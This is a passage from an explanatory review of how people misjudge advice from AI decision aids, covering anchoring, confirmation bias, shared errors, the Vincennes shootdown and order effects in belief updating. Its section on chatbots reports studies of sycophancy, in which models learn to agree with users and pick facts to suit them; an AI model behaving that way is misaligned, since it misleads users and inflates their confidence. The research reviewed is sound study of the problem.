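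A person can also follow the AI the right number of times but on the wrong cases. Suppose she and the aid disagree on 20 cases, and the aid is right on 14 of them. If she follows it on 14 cases picked at random, she will get about 11.6 right on average, whereas always following it would give her 14. Guo and colleagues call the loss from choosing the wrong cases discrimination loss, and separate it from the loss caused by following too often or too seldom. They reanalysed a 2021 experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. The participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance much less than following it on the wrong questions did.

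A fair test of a remedy therefore has to count both the wrong recommendations that users follow and the right ones they reject. Suppose an aid is right in 90 of 100 cases, and a warning makes its users reject half of its wrong recommendations and a tenth of its right ones. If each case has two options, they gain 5 correct decisions and lose 9. The warning has halved their commission errors but made their decisions worse overall. With an aid that is right in only 60 of 100 cases, the same warning would gain 20 correct decisions and lose 6.

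### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far people move towards advice. Weight of advice is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates that 20% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, the AI's estimate is 40% and the pathologist settles on 30%, the weight is (30 − 20) / (40 − 20) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 1 means they adopted it, and a negative weight means they moved away from it.

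*Stuck on Suggestions* gives 0.5 as the generally rational weight for well-meant, independent advice, and notes that people in older studies averaged about 0.3. But 0.5 is right only if the person and the adviser are equally accurate. If their errors are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the best weight is

(person's typical error)² / [(person's typical error)² + (adviser's typical error)²]

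If a person is typically 10 points out and an aid is typically 5 points out, the best weight to give the aid is 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.8. Someone who moves only halfway towards the aid's answer is relying on it too little.

A weight well above zero is thus weak evidence of bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports that the AI's figure influenced the pathologists' final estimates nearly as much as their own first estimates did, and treats this as confirmation of anchoring bias. But this is also close to the weighting that the paper describes as rational. To tell whether the pathologists gave the AI too much weight, one would need to compare its accuracy with theirs.

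Researchers also cannot calculate a weight when the first estimate equals the advice, because the formula divides by zero. They therefore miss any effect of the agreement, such as on the person's confidence or willingness to look further. When the first estimate is close to the advice, a small change of mind can produce an extreme weight. A person who goes from 39 to 42 after advice of 40 has a weight of 3. Researchers often cap such values at 0 or 1, which hides cases where people move past the advice or away from it.

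One alternative divides the size of the person's change in estimate by that change plus the remaining distance to the advice, ignoring direction. The result is always between 0 and 1, but opposite reactions can get the same score. With a first estimate of 20 and advice of 40, final estimates of 10 and 25 both score 0.25, although 10 is further from the advice and 25 is closer to it. Neither measure shows whether the person checked anything before changing their estimate.

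The weight people give to advice is more informative when an experiment varies the advice. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence as a task becomes more difficult* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) reports three experiments in which 1,500 people estimated the number of people in photographs, saw advice and estimated again. In the first experiment, where all the advice was correct, people gave it about 0.11 more weight when it was attributed to an algorithm rather than to the average guess of 5,000 people. The gap was wider for harder photographs. In the third experiment, half of the advice was double the true number, and people gave this advice less weight. They could partly tell good advice from bad, probably because they could see the crowd for themselves. Participants in Marcoccia and colleagues' 2026 study did not have the films in front of them, so they had less information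 for judging the advice.

### Do people anchor on AI advice?

In a 1974 experiment on anchoring, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who saw 10 estimated 25%, and people who saw 65 estimated 45%. The wheel's number had nothing to do with Africa, so it should not have influenced their estimates.

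Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, which appeared in a journal in 2022, argue that people treat an AI's answer as an anchor and do not move far enough from it. They describe the bias with a modified form of Bayes' rule:

odds of an answer = (starting odds)^γ × (strength of the person's own evidence)^α × (strength of the AI's output)^β

For a rational person, all three exponents equal 1. Anchoring on the AI means β is greater than 1, so the AI's output counts for more than it should. Confirmation bias means γ is greater than 1, so the starting belief counts for too much. A higher β makes agreement with the AI more likely, so Rastogi and colleagues use agreement to measure anchoring.

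In the first experiment, 47 online workers predicted whether students would pass a class from ten facts about each student. During 15 practice cases, the researchers told them that the AI was 85% accurate, which was true of those cases. The workers then judged 36 students with the AI's prediction on screen, in blocks that allowed 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student. The researchers had reversed a correct prediction for eight of these students, which lowered the AI's accuracy on the 36 to 58.3%. Workers rejected the reversed predictions 48% of the time with 10 seconds and 67% with 25 seconds. This upward trend was only just statistically significant. They rejected only about 10% of the other predictions, whatever the time limit.

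People often can't spend more time on every case, so Rastogi and colleagues proposed spending the extra time on the cases where the AI's confidence is lowest. They tested this with 479 people and a weaker AI that lacked three of the ten facts.

| Group | Seconds per case | Accuracy overall | Accuracy when the AI was unsure and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, equal time | about 18 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
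| AI, random time | 10 or 25 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, more time when it was unsure | 25 if unsure, 10 if sure | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence shown | 25 if unsure, 10 if sure | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Extra time alone made almost no difference. Combining it with a label showing whether the AI's confidence was low or high helped, but no group saw the label without the change in time, so the label may explain the whole benefit. Overall accuracy hardly differed between the groups, and the AI alone scored 60%.

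Collins (2025) objects in the blog post *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* that this is not anchoring. An AI's prediction, unlike the number on the wheel, carries information, and the researchers had told participants that this information was very good. When the AI was wrong, participants could have matched the group without AI only by ignoring it completely. Collins also points out that people with the AI did much better than people without it when it was right, and that the groups that followed the AI less when it was wrong also followed it less when it was right. He thinks the more common problem is that people stray too far from good advice.

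Collins is right about the label, as Rastogi and colleagues' own model shows. If a participant believes that the AI is 85% accurate, its prediction favours an answer by 0.85 / 0.15, or 5.7 to 1. Suppose the student's record favours the opposite answer by 3 to 1. The combined odds still favour the AI's answer by almost 2 to 1, so the participant should follow it even with β equal to 1. If she had known that the AI was right on only 58.3% of cases, its prediction would have favoured its answer by only 1.4 to 1, and she should have overridden it. Much of the agreement could therefore come from the false 85% figure.

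Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can call a decision biased only if participants had enough information to work out the best one. They examined 39 studies from 2018 to 2021 that claimed to find flaws in people's decisions with AI, and only 10 gave participants enough information in at least one condition. Even then, some researchers stated an accuracy for the AI that did not match the cases participants saw.

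Participants in the first experiment heard the same false figure whatever their time limit, so the figure cannot explain the effect of time. The rule for checking can explain it, because someone with 10 seconds may not get through ten facts about a student, which leaves her with weaker evidence of her own and more reason to defer to the AI. Rastogi and colleagues accept that stopping early can be a rational trade-off between time and accuracy. To demonstrate anchoring, experimenters would have to tell participants the AI's true accuracy, measure how good participants' own evidence was, and show that participants still gave the AI too much weight.

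Collins's claim that people usually move too little towards good advice is less secure. He cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies, in which people working with an AI usually did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. This shows that people waste good advice, but they could do so by following it in the wrong cases, as in Guo and colleagues' reanalysis, rather than too rarely. The newer eardrum experiment, published in 2025, gives Collins some support. Always following the fictitious AI would have given 86% accuracy, while participants who saw its output reached roughly 75%. If they had trusted it more, they would probably have been more accurate overall but made more commission errors.

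## Confirmation bias when the aid agrees or disagrees with the user

People may also not follow good advice because it contradicts something they already believe. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by the psychologist Raymond Nickerson, who described confirmation bias as mostly unintentional. In people using a decision aid, the bias can affect which evidence they look for, how they interpret ambiguous evidence, and how much weight they give to the aid's agreement or disagreement.

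The doctor in the chest-pain case searched selectively when she did not ask about stairs. A chatbot makes this easy, because she can ask it for the signs of a strained muscle and get a list with nothing about the heart. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) describes an older study in which 13% of psychiatrists looked for evidence supporting their first diagnosis and neglected evidence against it. These psychiatrists were more likely to reach a wrong diagnosis.

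She then has to interpret what she finds, and if she expects a strained muscle, she may see a slightly odd ECG as an old, harmless change. People can treat an AI's explanations in the same way. In a study from before 2025 that Rosbach and colleagues summarise, Wysocki and colleagues asked people to decide whether to admit or discharge cancer patients with COVID-19. Participants used the AI's explanations to justify their first decisions, but kept those decisions when the explanations contradicted them.

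Finally, the user decides how much weight to give the aid's opinion. Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in AI assisted CRDM* (clinical reasoning and decision-making) uses "confirmation bias" for uncritically accepting an AI's output when it agrees with the clinician's intuition, and "rejection bias" for dismissing it without proper thought when it disagrees. Both are confirmation bias in the broader sense, but the first leaves in place mistakes that the clinician and the AI share, while the second makes the clinician miss the AI's corrections.

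### False confirmation and shared errors

False confirmation occurs when a person makes a wrong judgement and an aid strengthens it by making a similar mistake. It is hard to notice because nothing seems wrong. When the person and the aid disagree, the person can at least tell that one of them has made an error.

Agreement between the person and the aid is good evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes. In the earlier example, there are two possible answers, and the aid is right in 90 of 100 cases and the person in 80. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 2 cases. If they find the same cases hard, both might be wrong in 8, even though each is as accurate as before.

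| Out of 100 cases | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 78 |
| Only the aid right | 18 | 12 |
| Only the person right | 8 | 2 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 8 |
| Chance that they are right when they agree | 97% (72 of 74) | 91% (78 of 86) |
| Chance that the aid is right when they disagree | 69% (18 of 26) | 86% (12 of 14) |

When the person and the aid tend to make the same errors, they agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence, barely better than the aid's answer alone, which is right 90% of the time. Disagreement should make the person more willing to accept the aid's answer. Confirmation bias makes people too confident when the aid agrees with them and too reluctant to change their minds when it disagrees.

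Whether the errors are independent or shared also affects whether a check is worthwhile. For the clerk with the invoices, a check cost 3 dollars and saved an average of 8. When she and the aid agree, a check saves about 2.20 dollars on average if their errors are independent, so she can sensibly skip it. If their errors are shared, it saves about 7.40 dollars, so she should check. She can't tell from a single invoice whether the errors are shared, but if the firm knows how accurate she and the aid are, it can count how often they agree. Independent errors would produce agreement on about 74% of invoices, so agreement on 86% would be a warning that the errors are shared.

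A user and an AI aid may make the same error for several reasons. The aid may depend on the user's own opinion, as the HEART score does when the doctor grades the history. A faint fracture may be hard for both a radiologist and an AI to see. Developers may also have trained the AI on diagnoses by doctors with the same habits as its users. *Beyond AI advice* proposes having the person and the AI judge separately, which prevents the first problem but not the other two.

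Rosbach and colleagues take the term "false confirmation" from Rosenbacke, who studied medical professionals assessing the risk of recurring ear infections with an AI's help. When the AI agreed with a wrong diagnosis, almost none of the doctors changed it, and these cases made up two-thirds of all errors in the study. This suggests that the doctors and the AI often failed on the same patients. A doctor working alone would probably have kept many of these wrong diagnoses, so the study does not show that the AI caused two-thirds of the errors. The AI's agreement does harm when it stops a doctor from catching the mistake by ordering a test or asking a colleague.

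How often this happens matters to a debate about second opinions described in *AI and XAI second opinion*. Kempt and Nagel would let an AI provide the second opinion unless it differs greatly from the first doctor's. Jongsma and Sand want a second human opinion whether or not the AI agrees. In the example above, a hospital that asked a second doctor only about disagreements would need 26 consultations per 100 cases if errors were independent, and would miss the 2 cases in which the first doctor and the AI were both wrong. If errors were shared, it would need only 14 consultations but would miss 8 such cases. Under Kempt and Nagel's rule, fewer consultations can therefore mean more missed errors. Jongsma and Sand's rule would require 100 consultations, and even then the second doctor may make the same mistake as the first.

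### Telling confirmation bias from automation bias

People with automation bias would accept an aid's advice whatever they believed beforehand, while people with confirmation bias would accept it mainly when it fit their beliefs. Comparing how often people accept advice that agrees with them and advice that disagrees is not enough to distinguish the two biases.

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues tested how 81 members of the public responded when an AI agreed or disagreed with their diagnoses. Participants read descriptions of symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence. They then heard a scripted AI recommendation and chose again. They changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of trials when the AI disagreed and 1.2% when it agreed. Their confidence rose after agreement and barely changed after disagreement. Whether the AI's voice was human-like or machine-like made no difference.

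An unbiased person would also change her mind after disagreement and not after agreement, although the researchers call this pattern a strong confirmation bias. Suppose she is 70% sure of one of two diagnoses and the aid is right 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, she should multiply her odds by 4 if the aid agrees and divide them by 4 if it disagrees. In the table below, a person with automation bias uses 16 instead of 4. A person with confirmation bias multiplies by 8 after agreement but divides by only 2 after disagreement.

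| Confidence in the first diagnosis, starting at 70% | Aid agrees | Aid disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 90% | 37% |
| Automation bias | 97% | 13% |
| Confirmation bias | 95% | 54% |

Only the person with confirmation bias keeps her diagnosis when the aid disagrees. The participants who changed theirs in nearly half of such trials may have been sensible or too trusting. We can't tell which, because the experiment had no right answers and didn't state the AI's accuracy. The confidence ratings after disagreement are also hard to interpret because they combine ratings from people who kept their diagnosis with ratings from people who changed it.

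In a better experiment, researchers would tell participants how accurate the aid is, ask how likely they think each diagnosis is, assign agreeing or disagreeing advice at random, and then ask for the probabilities again. Moving too far towards the advice, whether it agreed or disagreed, would be evidence of automation bias. It would be evidence of confirmation bias if participants moved too far towards agreeing advice and not far enough towards disagreeing advice. A group without advice would show how often people change their minds on a second look, and a log of what participants opened would show whether agreement had made them stop searching.

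With numerical estimates, people can also seem to favour advice close to their own view when they don't. Someone who always moves halfway towards the advice will go from 20 to 22 after advice of 24, and from 20 to 40 after advice of 60. She ends 2 away from the first piece of advice and 20 away from the second, although she gave both the same weight. Rosbach and colleagues therefore calculated separate weights for near and distant advice in their experiment with pathologists, half of which was done under time pressure, and found that the pathologists gave near advice more weight. Even this could be partly sensible, since an estimate far from an expert's own is more likely to be badly wrong.

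Research on advice from other people provides stronger evidence of asymmetry. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants bet money on their judgements and could change the bet after seeing a partner's opinion. Agreement raised their bets more than disagreement lowered them. Participants also took account of the strength of a partner's opinion only when the partner agreed.

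Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) had mental health professionals and students diagnose a written case, then showed them a triage recommendation (what care a patient needs and how soon) presented as coming from an AI. Participants trusted the recommendation more, and were more likely to accept it, when it matched their own diagnosis. According to Rosbach and colleagues, psychologists who rated their own expertise more highly were more sceptical of advice that differed from their opinion.

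People's tendency to trust an aid more when it agrees with them fits confirmation bias, but it can also be reasonable. If a diagnostician is usually right, an aid that reaches the same conclusion is probably a good one. The same reasoning leads a poor diagnostician to trust a poor aid. The trust is therefore only as justified as people's confidence in their own judgement, and self-rated expertise is a weak guide to whether that confidence is justified.

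Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) avoided part of this problem by varying the case instead of comparing people with different opinions. In their first experiment, 605 people in the Netherlands saw a prediction of how well teachers would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. The second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants followed a prediction of poor performance more often when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, and it was about as strong for human as for algorithmic advice.

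A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not find selective adherence, so the evidence for it comes from the public and not from officials. The experiment took place soon after a Dutch scandal in which the authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud, and the researchers suggest that this had made officials more alert to discrimination. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. The experiments also don't rule out automation bias in general, since people could rely too much on both algorithms and human experts.

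More recent studies show that doctors often give up their first opinion. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians assessed ear images before and after seeing an AI's recommendation. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments, and they accepted the AI's recommendation in 395 of those (79%). Their final diagnosis was right in 96% of the cases where they accepted it and 32% of those where they rejected it. Over all 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 initial errors and changed 46 right answers to wrong ones.

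Professors accepted contradictory recommendations from the AI less often than junior residents did, 66% of the time compared with 80%. This could reflect confirmation bias, but the professors also had better reasons to disagree. When they rejected the AI's recommendation, their final diagnosis was right in 11 of 26 cases, compared with 8 of 48 for junior residents. The professors were still wrong in most of these cases, so some of them probably trusted their own judgment too much.

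Clinicians abandoned a right answer in 46 cases. In 33 of them, the AI had agreed with that answer, so its advice can't easily explain the change.

Doctors' confidence is not a reliable sign that they were right to change an answer. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025), doctors examined recordings of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. With AI support, they changed 91 wrong answers to right ones and 31 right answers to wrong ones. Their average confidence rose from 3.44 to 4.23 when they corrected a wrong answer, and from 2.80 to 3.77 when they abandoned a right one. The second increase was not statistically significant, partly because there were fewer such cases, but it was at least as large as the first.

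### Chatbots that adapt to the user

Unlike a risk score, a chatbot's answer can depend on what the doctor hopes to hear, because her question may reveal it. If she writes "this looks like a strained muscle, doesn't it?", the chatbot receives her opinion along with the facts of the case. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly, so a chatbot may learn to agree with its users, which researchers call sycophancy.

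A sycophantic chatbot gives a biased user confirmation she would otherwise have to look for. Suppose a doctor's first diagnosis is right 80% of the time, and a chatbot that hasn't been shown it agrees with 90% of her right diagnoses and 10% of her wrong ones. If the chatbot agrees, she should be about 97% sure. Now suppose the chatbot is shown her diagnosis first and agrees with 95% of the right ones and 75% of the wrong ones. Its agreement should then make her only about 84% sure, though the two answers may look identical on the screen.

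Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show mathematically that even someone who reasons perfectly will grow more certain of her current theory without getting any closer to the truth if she doesn't know that a chatbot is choosing examples to fit it. They tested this with 557 people and a modified version of a classic puzzle, in which players try to discover the hidden rule that the numbers 2, 4, 6 follow. Many players guess a rule that is too narrow, such as "even numbers going up by two", and then see only examples that fit. An ordinary language model hindered discovery and raised confidence about as much as one instructed to be sycophantic. People who received examples drawn at random from the true rule discovered it five times as often.

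Other experiments concern opinions and personal disputes. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) report three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed political topics with chatbots. Chatbots that agreed with people made them more extreme in their views and more certain of them, while chatbots that challenged people had the opposite effect. (Designers have tried aids that present the opposing case for a similar reason.) People also considered the agreeing chatbots unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased. The one-sided choice of facts made people more certain, whereas validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. A chatbot that stopped complimenting users but still selected facts to suit them could therefore do much the same harm.

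In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives. Participants who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again, so a developer would not see the problem in users' ratings.

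None of these experiments tested professionals on cases with serious consequences. They show that agreement from a chatbot can make people more confident without good reason, but they don't show how often it leads a doctor to keep a wrong diagnosis.

### The USS Vincennes in 1988

People can also hold on to a false belief when the machine has the right information. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that served both civilian and military aircraft. Minutes later the Vincennes shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board.

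The ship's Aegis system tracked aircraft by radar, but the crew had to work out what they were. Soon after the airliner took off, a crew member picked up a military identification signal and announced that the aircraft was an F-14 fighter. Cox (2018) writes in *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history, that the signal most likely came from an F-14 on the ground. The airliner was sending a civilian signal, but Iranian military aircraft sometimes sent that too, so it did not rule out an F-14. A sailor looked for the flight in the timetable and missed it, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and the airports were in different time zones. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody else questioned the F-14 label.

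The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that the ship's captain, William Rogers, received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. A crew member then reported that it was descending, as an attacking fighter might, but it was climbing and was above 13,000 feet when the ship fired. Between 20 and 30 seconds after the first report of a descent, Rogers decided to fire.

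Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, concluded that stress and a fixed idea of the situation may have caused crew members to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack they expected. He called this "scenario fulfillment". It is confirmation bias in reading evidence, and the reverse of automation bias, because the crew would have done better to believe the display.

Three other crew members supported the report of a descent, but the investigators could not establish that they had reached this conclusion independently. If they had heard their colleague's report first, their agreement did little to rule out a simple misreading. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the altitude error by far the most puzzling mistake and acknowledged that the investigation could not reconcile the crew's belief with the recorded data.

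Cox has a different explanation. The Vincennes first tracked the airliner under the number 4474. The computer then switched to 4131, the number another American ship, USS Sides, was using for it, and gave 4474 to a US Navy jet descending towards its carrier. When Rogers asked about 4474, he got an answer that was correct for the jet, not the airliner. *The Vincennes incident*, a paper from the Naval Postgraduate School, examines the same mix-up as one possible explanation. The mix-up would also account for a second error, about the airliner's speed. *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* (Los Angeles Times, 1988) reported that the crew thought the airliner was flying at fighter speed, and Cox gives the reported speed as 450 knots when the airliner was flying at about 360.

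The swapped number seems to explain the false reports better than several people misreading the same display, because it accounts for both the speed and the descent. But it does not rule out confirmation bias. The ship's own radar still showed the airliner climbing under its new number, and people who already believed an F-14 was attacking had little reason to look again. The display also made checking harder, and Crowe recommended adding a way to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

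Crowe also doubted that the altitude report was decisive. An aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked, this one was heading straight for the ship, and it had not answered repeated warnings. Iranian fighters had used the same airfield in an attack that April. Crowe wrote that Rogers had no other prudent choice, given what he had in mind. If Crowe was right, the mistaken report of a descent shows how people can misjudge evidence under pressure but does little to explain why 290 people died.

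The captain of the Sides, David Carlson, reached a different conclusion about the same aircraft. He too had heard that it was an F-14. He aimed his ship's missile radar at it, which would probably have made a fighter react, but the aircraft did not. His own radar showed it climbing, and he detected none of the emissions he would expect from an F-14, so he decided that it was an airliner. The comparison with Rogers is not perfect, because Carlson was not fighting a gun battle while the aircraft headed for his ship. But he had looked for evidence that could prove the F-14 label wrong. He didn't tell the Vincennes his conclusion, because he assumed that its more advanced radar gave Rogers a better picture.

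## Recency bias and the order in which information arrives

The report that Flight 655 was descending fitted what Captain Rogers already believed, and it was one of the last things he heard before he decided to fire, within half a minute. Either confirmation bias or a recency effect could have led to that decision. Telling them apart would require knowing what he would have done if the same report had reached him several minutes earlier, followed by other news.

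People use "recency bias" for two different mistakes. The first is giving too much weight to the latest evidence about a case. The doctor in the chest-pain case makes this mistake if she discharges the man because the low score came last. The second is giving too much weight to the aid's latest success or failure when deciding whether to trust it. The doctor makes this mistake if she ignores the score because the software missed a heart attack yesterday, or follows it because the software caught one.

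Researchers need different experiments to study each mistake. To study the weight of late evidence, they present the same facts of a case in different orders. To study trust, they vary when an aid's errors occur while keeping its overall accuracy the same.

### The belief-adjustment model

In 1992 the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed the belief-adjustment model to explain why order matters. In the model, a person adjusts a belief after each piece of evidence and uses the result as the starting point for the next adjustment. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, give a simple version, in which belief runs from 0 to 1 and the strength of the evidence from −1 to +1:

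new belief = current belief + weight × strength of the evidence

The weight is 1 minus the current belief for positive evidence and the current belief itself for negative evidence. Each item therefore moves belief in proportion to the room left in that direction. A belief of 0.8 can rise by only 0.2 but can fall by 0.8, so negative evidence affects it more than positive evidence does.

Suppose the doctor starts at 0.5, meaning she thinks heart trouble is as likely as not. The man's jaw pain has a strength of +0.6, and the low score −0.6. If she hears about the jaw first, her belief rises by 0.5 × 0.6 to 0.8, then falls by 0.8 × 0.6 to 0.32. If she sees the score first, her belief falls to 0.2, then rises by 0.8 × 0.6 to 0.68.

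| Order | Start | After the first item | After the second item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaw pain, then low score | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| Low score, then jaw pain | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.68 |
| Bayes' rule, jaw pain first | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Bayes' rule, low score first | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Under Bayes' rule, evidence that takes her from 50% to 80% multiplies the odds by 4. Equally strong opposing evidence divides them by 4, so she should end at 50% whichever item comes first. Her drop from 80% to 32% divides the odds by 8.5, so she has treated the second item as much stronger than the first.

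In this version of the model, the gap between the two final beliefs equals the product of the two strengths, ignoring their signs. Here it is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, whatever her starting belief. With two weak items of 0.1 each, the gap would be only 0.01. Order should therefore matter most when strong pieces of evidence conflict. It should not matter if both items point the same way. Items of +0.6 and +0.2, for example, move her belief from 0.5 to 0.84 in either order. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, also use the model to predict that financial decisions will show strong recency for mixed news and no order effect for consistent news.

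In the full model, people can also differ in how sensitive they are to positive and negative evidence. If the doctor were half as sensitive to both, the gap in the example would shrink from 0.36 to 0.09.

The model predicts primacy rather than recency when people judge only once, after they have received everything, because the first item can serve as the starting point for a single adjustment that covers the rest. An interface that prompts users for a new estimate after every test result might therefore produce recency in people who would have shown primacy if they had judged once at the end.

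### Tests on students and doctors

Experiments that ask for a judgement after each item of evidence often find recency effects. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports them for conflicting evidence, and they were larger when the items were further apart in value, as the model predicts. Participants still showed recency effects after training meant to help them understand the task.

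Practice with feedback worked better in *Human Belief Revision and the Order Effect* (Wang, Zhang and Johnson, 2000). In the study, 140 students played the commander of a warship and judged whether aircraft were friendly. They received two clues about each aircraft: whether it was on a commercial air route, and whether it answered a warning. They rated the chance that it was friendly from 0 to 100, before the clues and after each one.

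This experiment has a clear right answer, which does not depend on which clue came first. In the group that practised with equal numbers of friendly and hostile aircraft, each clue favoured one side by 2 to 1, so a clue suggesting a friendly aircraft and a clue suggesting a hostile one cancelled out. Half of the practice aircraft with one of each were friendly. Two other groups practised with three times as many friendly as hostile aircraft, or the reverse, so for them the right answer was a 75% or 25% chance that the aircraft was friendly.

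Before any practice, the average final rating was 41.9 when the bad clue came last and 50.8 when the good clue came last. The nine-point gap is modest, but the averages fall on either side of the midpoint, where a small change can switch a judgment from "friendly" to "hostile".

The students then practised on four blocks of 36 aircraft and could find out each one's true identity. They still showed recency after the first block, but not after the third or fourth. Wang and colleagues think people with little experience have little confidence in their beliefs, so they overreact to the next piece of information. In two of the three groups, practice also significantly reduced how far the ratings swung after each clue. Wang and colleagues object that the belief-adjustment model attributes such differences in sensitivity to the individual and doesn't explain where they come from.

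By the end of the third block, the students had seen 108 similar cases and could check the answer to each. An emergency doctor rarely gets practice like this, since she may never learn what happened to a patient she sent home. Her years of work may therefore do less to reduce recency bias than a few hours of simulation.

Chapman, Bergus and Elstein (1996), in *Order of Information Affects Clinical Judgment*, found a recency effect in doctors, including the more experienced ones. Family doctors read about a patient with a history of lung cancer, a new neurological disturbance that had passed, and a normal brain scan. They estimated the probability of a brain tumour and of a transient ischaemic attack (TIA), a brief interruption of the blood supply to part of the brain. They thought a TIA less likely when the lung cancer history came at the end of the description than at the beginning.

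Chapman and colleagues found recency both in doctors who gave estimates after each piece of information and in those who gave them only once, at the end. The belief-adjustment model predicts primacy in the second group. That group may have shown recency because doctors form an opinion as they read, even when no one asks for it. If so, an interface that collects only one judgement would not prevent recency.

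The lung cancer was a fact about the patient, and none of the doctors in the experiment had a decision aid. A risk score from an aid might also get extra weight if it arrives last. People rely more on AI when they see its advice before making their own judgment, which suggests the opposite, but this isn't a clean test of order because people who judge first also have an answer to defend.

### Patriot officers and late information

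Research on officers trained to operate the Patriot air defence system shows that whether people give more weight to earlier or later evidence can depend on what the evidence means.

In *Examining the Effect of Information Sequence*, Adelman and Bresnick (1995) report an experiment with officers using the Patriot simulators at Fort Bliss, Texas. Under certain conditions, the order in which officers received the same information affected how they identified an aircraft and whether they engaged it. This effect agreed with the researchers' theoretical predictions, and they planned to test whether a modified display could remove it.

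But in a simulator study published in 1996, Adelman and colleagues found primacy. In *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing*, Adelman explains that experienced officers reinterpret information based on what they already know. They show primacy if they can explain away the latest information, and recency if they can't. Officers reinterpreted information this way both alone and in teams of two.

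Suppose an aircraft replies with the correct friendly code and then leaves the safe corridor. An officer may think the pilot has a navigation problem. If the aircraft instead appears outside the corridor before it replies, the officer may suspect an attack. That suspicion remains after the friendly reply arrives, even though the officer now has the same facts as in the first case.

The officer may be right to explain away the late fact, even though protecting an early belief in this way looks like confirmation bias. The mistake may occur when the facts arrive in the other order. Suppose friendly and hostile aircraft are equally common, and the code favours "friendly" by 4 to 1. Leaving the corridor favours "hostile" by 4 to 1 among aircraft in general, but by only 1.5 to 1 among aircraft that send the code, because friendly pilots who send the code and leave the corridor are often just lost.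 Together, the two facts favour "friendly" by 4 / 1.5, or about 2.7 to 1, a probability of 73%.

An officer who sees the code first and explains away the detour reaches 73%. An officer who sees the detour first, counts it at 4 to 1 and keeps that weight reaches 50% once the code arrives. A researcher would record a primacy effect, but the first officer was right to explain away the detour. The second officer's mistake was not reconsidering the detour after seeing the code.

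The belief-adjustment formula gives each item of evidence a fixed strength, so it can't represent how people's beliefs about a source changed what the evidence meant in an experiment by Barnett and colleagues. A judge had to decide whether five hidden sticks were longer or shorter than five inches on average. One contestant earned a reward if the judge said "longer", the other if the judge said "shorter", and each could show the judge one stick. A six-inch stick from the first contestant is weak evidence for "longer", so under the formula the judge's belief that the average was above five inches would rise a little.

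In an experiment with 723 participants, 485 expected a contestant to show the strongest evidence first. After seeing weak evidence, their belief in the contestant's side averaged 34.7 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 50.1 among the other 238. The 485 seem to have reasoned that a contestant with stronger evidence would have shown it. A user who expects an AI aid to give its best reason first might react to a weak reason in the same way, although the experiment involved no AI aid.

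An observer can't predict the direction of the effect on a Patriot crew from the order of the information alone. The observer also has to know whether the crew can think of an innocent explanation for the last thing they saw, which may depend on their training and on recent events.

### The order of an AI aid's mistakes

Most experiments on order effects with AI aids have varied when the aid makes its mistakes. In 2021 Nourani and colleagues reported that people who saw an aid give correct answers early relied on it too much and made more mistakes themselves, while people who saw its errors early underestimated what it could do. Both are primacy effects in trust, the opposite of a recency bias that gives too much weight to the aid's latest result.

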